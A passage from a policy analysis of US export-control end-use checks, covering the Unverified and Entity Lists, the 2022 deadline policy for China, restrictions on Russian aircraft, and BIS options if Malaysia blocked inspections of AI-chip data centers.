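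The same rule extended the general test for the Entity List to cover a company at significant risk of acting against American interests, including because of circumstances "outside of its own control". A separate paragraph covers companies that themselves obstruct checks. In September 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed AR Sales, an Indian company, for evasive behavior that prevented checks and for diverting goods to Russia.

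The 60-day limits appear only in the memorandum, so BIS could change them without amending the regulation. Kurland told senators that BIS "may" list a company when a limit expires, not that it must.

BIS has often not used even the milder Unverified List. The May audit found that none of the 29 unverified checks connected with Russia and Belarus from fiscal year 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from 2023 did. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies in 19 cases. One company had not answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

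### What happened in China

Checks became much more common after the policy began. The table gives the June audit's count of post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong. Fiscal year 2023 began on October 1, 2022, six days before Axelrod's memorandum.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | about 32,600 |
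| 2023 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | about 10,300 |

These figures include Hong Kong, which probably explains why they show checks in years when Kurland said China allowed none. They also include the 23 checks that nobody carried out. Kurland counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the year after the memorandum. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that Axelrod had earlier given a figure of more than 90.

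BIS also started removing companies from the Unverified List. On October 7, it added 31 Chinese parties, including the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory, and removed nine. In December, it removed another 26 Chinese parties and one from Pakistan after confirming they were legitimate, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022).

The Russian government continued to prevent checks, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). By January 2024, BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. BIS also moved Yangtze Memory to the Entity List in December 2022, but said this had nothing to do with a blocked check.

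The timing suggests that the threat influenced China. BIS announced the removals 69 days after the memorandum, just after the second deadline for companies already on the Unverified List. But in September 2024 Axelrod himself said cooperation had improved after China's coronavirus lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). China began lifting its main restrictions in early December 2022, so many of the checks behind that month's removals had probably taken place before then.

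A better reason for doubt is that BIS removed nine Chinese companies from the Unverified List the same day it announced the policy. Seven of them had been added only in February 2022, according to Akin Gump. BIS must therefore have verified them before the new deadlines existed, which is hard to reconcile with Kurland's account of a complete halt to checks. Cooperation may already have been improving, and the threat of being put on the Entity List probably sped it up.

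Increasing the number of visits does not necessarily improve them. Coonen (2023), a former Pentagon official, told Congress nine months after the policy began that China was the only trading partner where the United States could not verify the final use of the technology it sent. A company that knows the date of a visit can move the expected machines into place beforehand. If BIS had visited the shell company in Malaysia during its first weeks, an officer would have found all 2,400 chips in their racks and might have rated the check favorable.

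### Does the policy still apply?

The policy appears to remain in place, although BIS's use of it depends on politics. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still warns companies that a prevented check can lead to either list. BIS also kept using the Unverified List after the change of administration. In April 2025 it added 18 companies from countries including China, Finland and Turkey, and removed five, according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* (2025).

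The second step then stopped working for a time, because BIS paused additions to the Entity List. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), by late June 2026 the pause had become the longest since 2008. Reuters reported that the interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing, but that the administration was holding back the additions to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. During those months, a Chinese ministry had little reason to fear that a blocked visit would put a company on the list. BIS showed it was willing to use the list again when it added Megaspeed in November 2026, though not over a blocked check in China.

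Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026) reports that David Peters, BIS's current head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for long periods. He agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable. His answer is weak evidence of Chinese cooperation, because BIS had received a draft of the June audit earlier that month and its managers had not been tracking unfinished checks.

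### Is it fair to the companies?

One objection is that BIS can cut off a company that has done nothing wrong. The Malaysian company could invite BIS to visit, show its records and still end up on the Entity List because a ministry refused the officer permission. The regulation explicitly allows this. Akin Gump pointed out that BIS did not say which of the 31 Chinese parties it had listed because of their government, so a company might not know what to fix.

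BIS can reply that the listing reflects risk and not guilt. The agency cannot tell honest companies from dishonest ones without visiting them, and exempting every company whose government blocks checks would give smugglers an ideal place to operate.

BIS can also argue that companies hurt by a listing will press their government to cooperate. When BIS put two units of the drugmaker WuXi Biologics on the Unverified List in February 2022, the company's Hong Kong shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. A large employer in that position will quickly contact its government. The removals in China fit this explanation, although nobody has published evidence of what the companies said to Beijing.

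This pressure works only where the government listens to the companies and wants them to keep trading with the United States. Russia was at war and already under heavy sanctions, so a few more listings made little difference. In Malaysia, a small data center company would have much less influence on the government than a national telephone company or a large American investor. BIS would therefore put more pressure on the government by threatening the whole industry, but doing so would also harm more companies that had done nothing wrong.

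BIS could make the policy fairer by applying a narrower restriction to companies that cooperate. If the owner consented to checks in writing, supplied its serial numbers and let in an independent auditor, BIS could restrict only its access to new AI chips instead of putting it on the Entity List, which would also cut off ordinary parts. The company would need to offer these things before the first deadline, because a promise made after the servers had disappeared would give BIS little assurance.

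### The planes that stayed in Russia

BIS faced a much tougher refusal after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of Boeing and Airbus planes owned by foreign leasing companies. Western governments banned the supply of planes and parts, and the owners demanded their planes back. In March, Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. More than 400 foreign-owned planes remained in the country.

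BIS responded by listing individual planes by tail and serial number. The first list, in March 2022, had 100 planes, and the total reached 183 by August. Under General Prohibition Ten, anyone in the world who refueled, repaired or supplied parts for a listed plane without permission risked a US penalty. BIS also barred the airlines from US-controlled goods. Kurland said that in fiscal year 2023 BIS issued or renewed 26 denial orders against Russian or Belarusian airlines.

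Russian airlines kept flying despite these measures. They carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024. They took parts from some planes to repair others and bought more through intermediaries. Customs records showed at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reaching Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as Tajikistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

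Flying abroad was harder because Russian airlines had to avoid countries where a court might seize a plane or a ground crew might refuse to service it. In June 2022, a Sri Lankan court briefly detained an Aeroflot plane in a dispute with its Irish owner. The passenger figures don't isolate the effect of the BIS list, since European and American airspace bans also cut Russia's international traffic. At most, the list made flying more expensive and confined many planes to Russia and friendly countries.

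Restrictions on the planes also became something to bargain with. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that when it relaxed them for the Belarusian airline Belavia, it authorized flights of certain planes between Belarus and most other destinations. A government that refuses to cooperate may therefore expect to negotiate an easing of any restrictions it faces.

### Would the same measures stop a server?

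BIS would find it harder to restrict the use of 150 servers by naming them than to restrict a plane that way. A plane has its registration painted on the outside, usually broadcasts its position and has to land in public view. The servers together weigh about 20 metric tons, fit in a few trucks and draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, little enough to go unnoticed in a large data center. Their owner can also sell their use to customers abroad without moving them, whereas a plane flown to another country can be refused fuel or seized there.

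BIS has some leverage because it can block replacement parts, but that leverage may take too long to matter. At the failure rate Meta reported for its H100s, about 9 percent of the Malaysian company's 1,200 chips would have a fault each year. Even if every fault destroyed the chip and BIS blocked all replacements, the company would still have about 750 working chips after five years, which it could combine into some 90 full servers. In reality, a restart fixes some faults, and smugglers would supply some parts. Power supplies, fans and cables fail too, but they are much easier to buy than Nvidia's chips.

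Withholding new chips should work better than withholding parts for old ones, because servers have shorter lives than planes. An airline can fly a plane for 25 years, so even a slow shortage of parts may eventually ground it. A data center may replace its servers after five years, before a shortage has done much damage. But it also needs new products sooner than an airline does. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, which is only two years older, so a company that can't buy the newer chip will soon struggle to compete.

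### What could BIS do if Malaysia refused?

Malaysia has so far gone along with the November 2026 rule. But suppose that in 2027 it barred BIS from visiting any data center in the country and refused to send its own inspectors instead.

BIS could respond without a new regulation, because most companies in that country already need a license for advanced chips. American officials might also treat the government's refusal to allow checks as tolerating evasion and carry out the threats in the November rule. The table compares five narrower responses.

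| Response | Could the company get more computing power? | What would BIS know about the 150 old servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all new licenses for Malaysia | Only from old, smuggled or non-US chips | Probably less than before |
| Set a national quota | Yes, but less | More, if better records raise the quota |
| Sell only to US-operated sites | It could rent from an American operator | Nothing new |
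| Lease access to chips in another country | Yes, over a network | Nothing new |
| Accept the gap | Yes | Only what the company reports |

**Refusing new licenses** would put the most pressure on the Malaysian government. Malaysia depends heavily on data center investment, so investors and lenders would demand a settlement. Refusal could also keep new chips from going missing. But as with Nvidia's halt on shipments, owners would lose their main reason to report, and a shortage of new chips would raise the price of old ones, so existing chips could become more likely to go missing.

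Some buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within days. Kessler estimated the following month that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, so it had few to spare for export. The risk grows as Chinese production grows. A data center that rebuilt its systems around Huawei's chips and software might not switch back to American chips when BIS lifted the ban, and the United States would have no right to know where the Huawei chips were.

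**A quota** would do less damage. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could set a similar cap for Malaysia and deduct every chip the country could not account for. If the 1,200 chips disappeared, Malaysia would lose 2.4 percent of its quota. The government and other data centers would have a reason to find them, but the company that sold them would bear almost none of the loss. BIS would also have to decide who got the remaining chips, and well-connected companies might get most of them.

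**Selling only to US-operated sites** would extend the preference that American-headquartered companies already have. BIS could obtain these companies' records and question their executives in the United States. It still couldn't enter their Malaysian buildings, so it would depend on their staff to count the chips. The Malaysian company could rent its building and power supply to an American operator, but it would lose the more profitable business of running the servers. Malaysia might reasonably see this as a demand to hand its industry to American companies.

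**Leased access** would keep new chips out of Malaysia. The company could rent computing power from a data center in Japan, where BIS might still be able to visit, and resell it to customers at home. The operator could cut off a suspicious user within minutes, which is impossible once a server has shipped. Leasing would not suit a hospital or bank that had to keep its data in Malaysia. The operator would also have to identify the final users, since the remote access rule would still apply to Chinese customers.

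**Accepting the gap** might be sensible for one small owner. The company's 1,200 chips are less than 1 percent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. BIS could keep collecting the company's reports and compare them with records from Nvidia and later buyers. But Thailand and Indonesia might notice that Malaysia had refused without penalty, and smugglers might choose the country with no inspections. A gap that covered every data center in Malaysia would be much harder for BIS to accept.

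A sensible first response would be to pause licenses for large new orders from locally owned data centers and offer to resume them once Malaysian inspectors confirmed the serial numbers. BIS could let American operators keep buying chips and let everyone else lease access. That would limit the harm to Malaysian customers and give their government a reason to change its mind.

BIS should also keep spare parts available. Suppliers could replace a faulty card only when the owner returned it, and report the card's serial number to BIS. If the Malaysian company returned cards at Meta's failure rate, BIS would receive up to about 110 serial numbers a year without sending anyone to Johor. A smuggler could still mail broken cards back from China, so the returns would not prove where the other chips were. But if a company with 1,200 chips stopped asking for repairs, BIS would have a good reason to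 ask whether it still had them.
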